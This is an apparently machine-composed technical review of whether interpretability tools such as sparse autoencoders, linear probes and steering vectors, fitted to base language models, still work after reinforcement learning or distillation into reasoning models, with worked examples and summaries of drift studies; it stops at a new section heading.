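# Do interpretability tools built on base models transfer to reinforcement-learned reasoning models?

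## The tools, the training stages and what transfer means

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode, and they fit many of their tools to the activations of one particular model. People usually end up using a further-trained version of the model that researchers first studied, and a tool fitted to the original may or may not work on it.

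A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. It usually starts as a base model, which has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason. Developers then train it to reason by reinforcement learning, by having it imitate a stronger model, or by some sequence of the two. These methods change a model in quite different ways, so a finding about interpretability tools on one kind of reasoning model may not hold for another.

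### The residual stream

Today's language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path between the layers as a residual stream: a running vector, one per token, that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from the vector through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its output back:

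x after the layer = x before the layer + the layer's output

At any depth, the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. When researchers can find a concept in this space, it usually appears as a direction rather than a single coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before, but a tool fitted before the rotation would no longer work. A tool can therefore fail to transfer even between two models that behave identically. In real models the coordinates are less arbitrary than this theory implies. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that some of them have special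 significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately. Even so, two separately trained models could still represent the same concept in different directions.

A reasoning model starts with the base model's weights and activation coordinates, and nothing in the later training rewards a wholesale rotation of those coordinates. It is therefore plausible that interpretability tools built on the base model can be reused on the reasoning model, but how well they work has to be tested.

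### Dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommend, it does so in two steps:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E turns the activation x, minus a learned offset c, into a list of scores, one for each direction in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D then multiplies each remaining score by its direction and sums the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and c to shrink the squared distance between x and x̂. An older design replaces TopK with a penalty on the total size of the scores, which also leaves few of them active but biases all of them toward zero.

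Each column of D is one feature's direction. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the passages on which it scores high and looking for what they have in common. The method is attractive because training requires no labels, but this also means that nothing in training ensures that the features are the ones that matter for behavior. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) note in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that SAEs find directions that explain variance in the activations, and that these directions need not be causally important.

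A linear probe is much simpler. It is a classifier that computes one number from an activation,

score = w·x + b

where w is a learned list of weights, b is an offset, and a high score means that the property in question (a harmful request, say, or a false statement) is probably present. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, spells out a consequence that matters for reuse. The score depends only on the component of x along w, so later training can push activations a long way in any perpendicular direction without changing the probe's output at all. The usual measure of a probe is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

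Steering vectors act on the model. The common recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, takes a set A of prompts that show a behavior to suppress and a set B of prompts that show the behavior to bring out, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean of B − mean of A

While the model runs, the researcher replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses one pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. The researcher chooses the layer and α by trial and error on the original model, so both are part of the tool, along with v.

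All of these are lists of numbers in one model's coordinates. E and D contain directions, w and v are directions, and each was suited to the activations it was derived from. The preprocessing is also specific to one model, since Tsatsos rescales every coordinate by its mean and spread over the training prompts before applying the probe.

Refitting every tool for each new model would make transfer unnecessary, but it takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Collecting activations requires running the model, and Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) calls this an engineering challenge in itself for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, relied on its own inference and training infrastructure. A new dictionary also has new features,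 which researchers have to interpret from scratch after training.

Probes take little work by comparison. A few hundred labeled examples are enough, according to Tsatsos, but each successor model requires gathering prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe again, and all four base models in that study had at least two successors within months. How much of this work has to be repeated depends on the label. Prompts labeled for whether the request is harmful can be reused with the next model, but a label for whether an answer is deceptive applies only to what one model wrote, so the next model's answers need their own labels.

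### Routes to a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem, an automatic check compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The algorithm was GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem:

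advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so the problem provides no signal. The model doesn't have to match anyone else's reasoning, because the reward depends only on the answer and, in DeepSeek-AI's case, on putting the reasoning between the right tags.

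Much of the evidence on tools comes from two open model families trained the same way. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with no supervised stage and a reward of 1 or 0 based on the answer alone. They used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models from several developers, using only about 8,000 problems for each.

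In distillation, the later training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples from a stronger reasoning model. SFT raises the probability of each token in the example outputs. DeepSeek-AI made its DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models for two to three epochs on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

Other models have been trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card lists both on top of Qwen2.5-32B, and Venhoff and colleagues add that the SFT came first and used reasoning demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT, and then more reinforcement learning. Because both SFT rounds started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the weight changes from the first round of reinforcement learning were discarded, and that round affected the finished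 model only through the text it produced.

| Model or family | Starting point | Reasoning training | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models, 0.5B to 32B | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | RL-trained |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models: Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | RL-trained |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models | SFT on DeepSeek-R1 samples | Distilled |
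| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Mixed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and reinforcement learning, alternating | Mixed |

The published training settings suggest that distillation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both start from Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues gave Open-Reasoner-Zero about 1,200 updates at a learning rate of one millionth. DeepSeek-AI's batch size of 64 implies at least 25,000 updates for the distilled model, at a learning rate that starts sixty times higher and decays to a tenth of its initial value. Update counts and learning rates are only a crude guide to how far a model ends up from its base. Still, a tool that works after reinforcement learning may not work after distillation, and a tool's failure after distillation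 is weak evidence that it would fail after reinforcement learning.

A model's name is a poor guide to how it was trained. Many studies simply call the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models "reasoning models", but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that they had no reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B also skipped the reinforcement learning stages that its larger teacher went through. The starting model needs checking too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the general Qwen2.5-7B, so a dictionary fitted to the general model would be applied to a descendant of a different model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a base model.

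### Fit, meaning and effect

"The tool transfers" can mean at least three things, and a study that establishes one of them often leaves the others open.

Fit is the most basic form of transfer. A dictionary fits the later model if it still reconstructs that model's activations with little error. A stricter test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction and measures how much the model's predictions suffer. How good the fit looks depends on the measure, even when a dictionary is tested on the model it was trained on. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scored 98.2% against the baseline of wiping out the activation, but using its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A probe fits if its scores stay on the same scale as before. If every score rises by 3, the ranking and hence the AUC stay the same, but a fixed alarm threshold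 may now flag everything.

Meaning transfers if the tool's output stands for the same thing in both models. A feature that was active on admissions of error in the base model might be active on every "wait" in the reasoning model, even if reconstruction is excellent. This can be tested by looking at which inputs activate the feature, or by checking whether a probe still separates the cases it is supposed to separate.

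Effect is a causal test of whether adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, changes the reasoning model's behavior in the same way it changed the base model's. This is the only test that matters for steering vectors, because they are used only to change behavior.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that layer 12 of a base model adds a direction d to the residual stream whenever the last line of working contains an error. Layer 20 reads d and raises the score of the token "Wait" by 0.8 for each unit of it. A dictionary fitted at layer 15 includes d as a feature. When a researcher adds 5 units of d, the score of "Wait" rises by 4, which multiplies the token's odds by about 55, and the model starts checking its work.

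Now reinforcement learning changes layer 20 but not the layers below it. Layer 20 no longer responds to d, but to a different direction that tracks the number of steps since the last check. On any given text, the activations at layer 15 are unchanged, so the dictionary's reconstruction error is identical and the feature still activates on the same slips. The tool therefore passes on fit and on meaning. But 5 units of d now add 5 × 0 = 0 to the score of "Wait", so steering has no effect. Someone who checked only reconstruction error would have concluded that the dictionary was safe to reuse.

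Conversely, if training added a large new component that the dictionary has no direction for, reconstruction would get worse, but d might still drive "Wait" as before.

### Frozen tools against native tools

The basic experiment feeds the same inputs to both models and applies the base model's tool to the later model unchanged (the frozen tool). The frozen tool's result on the later model should be compared with its result on the base model and with the result of a native tool, which is the same kind of tool fitted to the later model.

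Comparing a reused tool with a native one helps show whether a drop in performance comes from reusing the tool or from the task being harder on the reasoning model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe has an AUC of 0.95 on the base model and 0.88 on the reasoning model. If a native probe reaches only 0.89, the property has become harder to read in the reasoning model, and refitting would gain almost nothing. If the native probe reaches 0.96, reuse lowers the AUC by 0.08, and refitting is probably worthwhile.

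Tsatsos's design follows this pattern closely. The frozen probe keeps its layer and the base model's rescaling, and the successor's own probe uses the same layer and prompts. All prompts are raw text without a chat template, so both models process identical tokens. Omitting the template makes the comparison clean but differs somewhat from how people use such models.

Native tools can also fail, which is another reason to include them. Goodfire fitted its dictionaries to DeepSeek-R1's own activations and still found that steering from the first token of the chain of thought did not work. It had to start steering after the model had written its usual opening ("Okay, so the user has asked..."). A researcher who tested only a frozen dictionary might have wrongly attributed this failure to transfer.

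Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 30% of features matched between runs for large dictionaries. A mismatch between a frozen and a native dictionary is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two native dictionaries differ from each other. Reconstruction error is easier to compare, provided that the frozen and native dictionaries had similar size, sparsity and training data.

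The experiment also needs a later model that differs from its base. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had barely changed from their bases. If a probe keeps working on a nearly unchanged model, that may be good news in practice, but it is weak evidence about models that received heavier training.

### New text and a new model

The choice of inputs can determine the result of a transfer test. Researchers usually fit base-model tools to ordinary text, often in short passages; Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens. DeepSeek-AI let DeepSeek-R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in training, about a thousand times as many. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. Reinforcement learning can also change what a model writes. The word "wait" hardly occurred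 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. Zeng and colleagues found that verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to about half.

When researchers apply a frozen tool to a reasoning model, the network has changed since the tool was fitted, and the model writes a kind of text that was rare or absent in the fitting data. How new the text is depends on the base model. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already checked and revised their work before any reinforcement learning, and much of the research on open reasoning models uses the Qwen2.5 family.

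Holding the text fixed separates the two. One takes chains of thought that the reasoning model has written and runs them through the base model, token by token, recording activations as if the base model had written them. Venhoff and colleagues do this in constructing their steering vectors, and the same trick serves as a control. Write error(model, text) for a frozen dictionary's reconstruction error. The total change splits into two parts:

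change of text = error(base, reasoning text) − error(base, ordinary text)

change of model = error(reasoning model, reasoning text) − error(base, reasoning text)

In an invented example, the error is 0.10 for the base model on ordinary text, 0.18 for the base model on reasoning text and 0.20 for the reasoning model on reasoning text. The change of text accounts for 0.08 of the increase and the change of model for 0.02. A study that reported only the first and last figures would show the error doubling after reasoning training, and readers would conclude that training had disrupted the activations. Most of the increase already appears when the base model is given reasoning text, so a dictionary fitted to the base model on that text would recover most of the loss.

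The effects of changing the model and changing the text can't be fully separated. The measured effect of changing the model may depend on the text used, because training may alter the model's activations on chains of thought far more than on ordinary text such as a news article. A careful study therefore reports all four combinations of model and text. Even then, no control removes the asymmetry that the reasoning model is processing its own words, while the base model may be processing text it would hardly ever have produced.

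Steering is harder to compare this way, because once an added vector changes a single token, the two models are no longer working from the same text. Researchers can measure how the vector shifts next-token probabilities on a fixed passage, which keeps the text constant but gives little information about long-run behavior. They can also let both models write freely, but then both the text and the model differ.

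## How far reasoning training moves a model's activations

A tool fitted to a base model is more likely to work on a reasoning model if reasoning training has hardly moved the activations. Researchers measure this representational drift by running the same text through the model before and after training and comparing the activations layer by layer. Most studies find that reinforcement learning causes far less drift than supervised fine-tuning, though one reports a large shift on prompts about tools. The common measures miss some changes that would break a frozen tool.

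### Four measures of drift

The simplest measure is the cosine between the two models' activations, x and y, for the same token:

cosine = (x·y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two activations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. It can stay close to 1 even when a change in the activations greatly affects a particular tool. Suppose an activation has length 10, and training adds 1 unit along a probe's direction w, perpendicular to the original activation. The cosine is 10/√101, or about 0.995. If the probe's negative examples used to score 0 and its positive examples 1, the same shift raises every negative example's score to 1.

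Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead of the activations themselves. Put the earlier model's activations for n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the later model's in Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each entry of K is the dot product of the earlier model's activations on two inputs, so K is a table of how similar those activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables.

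This makes CKA useful for comparing networks with unrelated coordinates, but it is a drawback here. If training rotates every activation by the same matrix R, then Y = XR and YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the tables are identical and CKA is exactly 1. A frozen probe would still fail. For example, a probe with w = (1, 0) scores the activation (3, 0) as 3, but a quarter turn moves that activation to (0, 3), which the probe scores as 0.

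CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have only two components, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and training leaves the larger one unchanged but replaces the smaller one with something unrelated. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though any probe or feature that relied on the smaller component is useless.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses a local variant of CKA called CKNNA. It computes the same ratio but counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbors in both models. This makes it more sensitive to small rearrangements among similar inputs, which a few big differences between topics can hide in CKA. Like CKA, it doesn't change when the activations are rotated, but a CKNNA of 0.94 isn't equivalent to a CKA of 0.94.

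Principal angles compare subspaces. Take the k directions in which each model's activations vary most, and write them as the rows of V (before training) and V′ (after). If σ₁ to σₖ are the singular values of VV′ᵀ, then

mean principal angle = average of arccos(σᵢ)

The angle is zero when both sets of directions span the same subspace. Tilting the subspace increases the angle, but rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't, and neither does any change outside the top k directions.

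### Small drift under reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on math, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and others with SFT on the same prompts. The SFT examples for math were correct solutions sampled from DeepSeek-R1, so those copies were in effect small distilled reasoning models. They then compared the models' activations with the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the tasks. They paired models with similar accuracy on the new task, since the SFT models might otherwise have drifted further simply by learning more. CKNNA similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Their learning rates for the two methods overlapped, and those for reinforcement learning were at least ten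 times the rate used for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found even less movement. They first trained base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, chat and worked solutions, a stage known as mid-training, and then applied GRPO. For three 8-billion-parameter models, they compared activations on Wikipedia, general web text and grade-school math problems before and after reinforcement learning. The lowest CKA at any layer was between 0.9993 and 0.9999, depending on the model and the text. One of the three models, Nemotron-H, mostly uses Mamba layers instead of attention, so the result isn't specific to standard transformers.

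CKA scores close to 1 are compatible with large changes in behavior. Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA-3.1's pass rate on 200 held-out math problems from 43.1% to 64.6%, while its CKA on math prompts never fell below 0.9996. The improvement may have needed very little change in the activations, or the change may have been in low-variance directions, which contribute little to CKA. Runwal and colleagues also averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt. If a feature disappears from one token in a hundred, the average moves by only a hundredth of the feature's size.

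Mid-training changed the same models' activations much more than reinforcement learning did. Granite-3.3's final layer had a CKA of about 0.63 with the base model on math problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia, and one late layer of Nemotron-H had a CKA of about 0.41 on math problems. The mid-training data included long reasoning examples, so this stage was partly SFT on reasoning. A tool fitted to the mid-trained model only has to work despite the small drift from reinforcement learning, while one fitted to the base model also has to work despite the larger change from mid-training.

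Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, examined public checkpoints and found consistently small principal angles after reinforcement learning and substantially larger ones after SFT. They also tested whether they could predict the trained model's outputs from the starting model by a straight-line approximation:

logits after ≈ logits before + gradient at the start × change in weights

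Logits are the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. To measure the error, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

For two models that both started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the error was 0.042 after GRPO and 17.9 after SFT on math and code. A small error suggests that each weight still affects the output much as it did before training. In this situation, called the lazy regime, a network's internal features stay nearly fixed.

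These checkpoints come from different developers, who did not match the amount of training. They include the heavily trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has an error of 12.7. DeepScaleR, produced by further GRPO on that distilled model, has an error of only 0.06 relative to it. The figures therefore reflect typical recipes for SFT and reinforcement learning, not the effects of equal amounts of each.

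*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the concerns of people who build probes and steering vectors. The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models on math and code, using RLVR or SFT, and tested them for refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other alignment properties. Across 60 combinations of model and test, scores changed by an average of 1.53 percentage points under RLVR and 4.96 under SFT. The SFT examples were reference solutions rather than long chains of thought, so the study doesn't test distillation.

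For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between the average activations of positive and negative examples:

ratio = distance after training / distance before training

The ratio stayed near 1 under RLVR. Under SFT it fell for several concepts, though stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems were comparatively stable. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance between the two averages correlated with changes in behavior, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. But the ratio doesn't depend on direction. If the averages are 4 units apart both before and after training, the ratio is 1 even if the new difference is perpendicular to the old one, and a frozen steering vector would then point the wrong way. The RLVR result shows that each concept's two averages stayed about as far apart, which is encouraging for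 native probes but less informative about frozen ones.

The weights provide better evidence against a hidden rotation than any of these similarity scores. To rotate the whole residual stream, training would have to change every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Rotating by a small angle in every plane changes each matrix, relative to its size, by about that angle in radians. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed Granite's weights by 0.0003 of their size overall and 0.0006 in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Any general rotation could therefore be a few hundredths of a degree at most. A few individual features could still have moved, because moving them might require changing only a small part of the matrices.

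Much of this evidence comes from models that were already instruction-tuned or mid-trained before reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-8B-Base result is an exception. Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Granite base model. Its weights changed by 0.04% of their size, almost the same as for the mid-trained version.

These studies are also limited by the inputs they used. Shenfeld and colleagues used encyclopedia paragraphs, Runwal and colleagues used passages and problem statements, and Elcock and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the model begins its answer. None of the three measured activations thousands of tokens into a chain of thought, where people would most want to use the tools on a reasoning model.

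### A large shift on tool prompts

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) report much more drift. They studied tool hallucination, where a model claims to use a tool it doesn't have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school math, then compared its activations with the original model's on math problems and on requests that required a missing tool. CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on math, but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers on the tool requests. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning preserves a model's representations for the kind of task it was trained on and disrupts others.

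The other experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. Training the same starting model on tool use instead of math lowered CKA in the early layers to between 0.86 and 0.88 on both tool prompts and math problems, so activations changed about as much in the training domain as outside it.

| Study | Model before reinforcement learning | Training task | KL coefficient | Inputs compared | Similarity after training |
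|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Math, chemistry or tool use | None | Wikipedia | CKNNA 0.94 |
| Runwal and colleagues | Three mid-trained 8B models | Math, code and science | 0.05 | Wikipedia, web text, math | CKA at least 0.9993 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math | Not given | Math | CKA above 0.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math | Not given | Tool requests | CKA below 0.75 in early and middle layers |
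| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tool use | Not given | Math, tool requests | CKA 0.86–0.88 in early layers |

A high learning rate might explain some of the conflict, but Yin and colleagues don't report theirs. The choice of layers can't explain it, because Runwal and colleagues' figures are minimums over all layers. Training length probably doesn't explain it either, since their runs lasted 1,000 steps. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, isn't a sufficient explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues found little drift without it.

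The inputs are a more promising explanation for the drop. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Runwal and colleagues measured similarity on tool requests, and reinforcement learning may change how a model processes a request for a missing tool while barely changing how it processes encyclopedia text. The format of the requests could also exaggerate the drop. Many of them follow one template ("Please use the ... tool to ..."), and CKA subtracts whatever all the inputs have in common. This leaves little variation, so a small shift in activations can greatly change how similar the inputs appear to one another. But inputs can't explain the whole drop, because on math problems alone, similarity was at most 0.88 in the early layers after Yin and colleagues' tool training and at least 0.9993 in Runwal and colleagues' models.

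The comparison may also be flawed because the models may have received different prompts. For one of its two tasks, Yin and colleagues' benchmark has separate system prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and only the one for reasoning models includes an instruction to think before calling a tool. They don't specify which prompt each model received in the CKA experiment. If the prompts differed, some of the measured drift came from the difference in text, and that drift could appear from the first layers onward. A drop in CKA that early would otherwise be surprising, since the effects of weight changes have had few layers to accumulate.

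It's also unclear whether the drift is closely related to the hallucinations. After training on tool use with a thinking step, the model hallucinated on 90.2% of requests when it had no tools, up from 34.8%. With the same training but no thinking step, it hallucinated on 41.4%. A CKA measurement on that second model would help show whether drift goes along with hallucination or with any reinforcement learning on tools, but Yin and colleagues don't report one. Running the *PRISM* checkpoints on the tool requests, with identical text and the same averaging over tokens, would also be useful. For now, high similarity on Wikipedia is weak evidence that a probe will work on agents that use tools.

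### Why the drift is usually small

Shenfeld and colleagues say the drift is small because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. Each GRPO update adjusts only the probabilities of answers the model has just produced, which were already fairly likely, whereas SFT can train the model to imitate text it would almost never have written.

GRPO also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A simplified algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The two methods that used the model's own outputs reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, so the source of the answers seems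 to matter more than the use of wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p. Discarding its wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. That divergence is −log p. Each step of reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward pushes the model toward this distribution, recalculated from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, training converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the original among those the model can represent. Real neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions.

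If the model is right a quarter of the time, the KL divergence, −log p, is about 1.39 for the whole answer. This adds up over tokens, so a 1,000-token answer averages only about 0.0014 per token. The change need not be spread evenly. For example, the answer might depend on one early word, where the model assigns probability 0.25 to the word that starts the right method and 0.75 to the one that starts the wrong method. Training then has to rerank only those two words, and the other 999 predictions can stay the same. To the extent that reinforcement learning works like this, it need not change most activations much.

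This argument is about outputs, and it supports weaker conclusions about activations. A model can change its activations without changing its outputs much, as the rotation example shows. In a toy image task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of an old one very well (R² of 0.96), while the size of the change in activations predicted it only moderately (R² of about 0.55).

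The same reasoning implies that SFT needn't cause large drift. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written by an RL-trained model, the fine-tuned model learned the task and forgot no more than the RL-trained model had. Drift depends on how far the examples are from what the model would have written. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned from the outputs of a much larger and quite different model, which is a reason to expect a lot of drift.

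KL penalties can also limit drift. When Elcock and colleagues added one to SFT, the average behavioral shift on two of their models fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with a coefficient of 0.5. Stronger penalties also partly restored the distances between concept averages. But their RLVR runs used a coefficient of only 0.005 and drifted less than any of the SFT runs, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. A penalty evidently helps, but it can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning moves models so little.

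A popular explanation is that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that its updates are sparse, leaving most parameters unchanged, while SFT updates are dense. Runwal and colleagues similarly report that only about 5% of parameters had changed by more than 1% of their value after reinforcement learning, compared with over 90% after mid-training. The matrices that determine what attention layers write to the residual stream were among the most affected.

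Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the sparsity is an artifact of bfloat16, a number format that stores only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, while a typical update at a learning rate of one millionth is around 0.000001. If the weights themselves are stored in bfloat16, rounding erases the update. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the updates weren't sparse.

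Rounding doesn't fully explain the result of Runwal and colleagues, because they count small changes as well as zero changes as "unchanged". But a special subset of active parameters isn't needed to explain their figure either. Suppose weights follow a bell curve around zero and training moves every one of them by 0.05% of a typical weight. About 4% would still change by more than 1% of their own value, because they started so close to zero. Granite's weights changed by 0.03% overall and 0.06% in the MLP layers, and 4.1% of them passed the 1% threshold, which is roughly what uniform tiny updates would produce.

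Sparsity is also a poor guide to drift in Nguyen and colleagues' data. The SFT model derived from Qwen3-8B-Base kept 69.5% of its parameters unchanged, compared with 53.8% for DeepScaleR, which was trained with GRPO, yet the SFT model's straight-line approximation error was about 300 times larger. The small size of the updates explains small drift better than their sparsity does. Before trying to repair a tool using only the "changed" parameters, it would be worth checking the number format.

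### Longer training and new abilities

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, tools built on the base model may cover most of what the reasoning model does. If it adds new abilities, the reasoning model may compute things that the base model had no features for. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth.

The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

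pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with many attempts. In their view, reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, and may eliminate rare ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *ProRL*, where they found that prolonged training let models solve more problems even with many attempts, particularly on synthetic reasoning tasks.

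Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by looking at the difficulty of the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math for 512 steps. Training on the full dataset lowered pass@128 on all three test sets, by between 0.9 and 5.1 points. Training only on hard problems raised it on two of them, by 1.1 and 0.2 points, and lowered it by 0.9 on the third. Those differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. The stronger evidence comes from problems the starting model never solved, where pass@128 rose steadily as training on hard problems continued. Over the same period the model got worse at easier problems, so its overall pass@k fell. If that trade-off is general, reinforcement learning should look beneficial on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget, and disappointing on standard math tests.

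Runwal and colleagues likewise report that Granite learned to solve coding problems on which it had failed all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Some of these problems were probably difficult but already solvable. Their comparison of starting points is more informative. Reinforcement learning on most of the base models left scores on a hard math competition near zero, while the same training after mid-training produced large gains. In these runs, reinforcement learning depended heavily on abilities gained in earlier training.

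Drift seems to grow with training. When Nguyen and colleagues extended their run on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the straight-line approximation began to break down. Runwal and colleagues found that most of the change in weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the change leveled off. This doesn't show that longer runs are safe, because they reduced the learning rate steadily to zero over the 1,000 steps. Some leveling off was inevitable, since the first 400 steps accounted for about 64% of the learning rate summed over the run.

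All of these runs are small. Elcock and colleagues trained for 150 to 200 steps and capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and the models in the activation comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps and could write far longer answers. A CKA of 0.999 after a short run on a small model is good evidence about similar runs, but little evidence of how far activations move in training at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scale.

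## Whether a base model's dictionary still reconstructs the reasoning model

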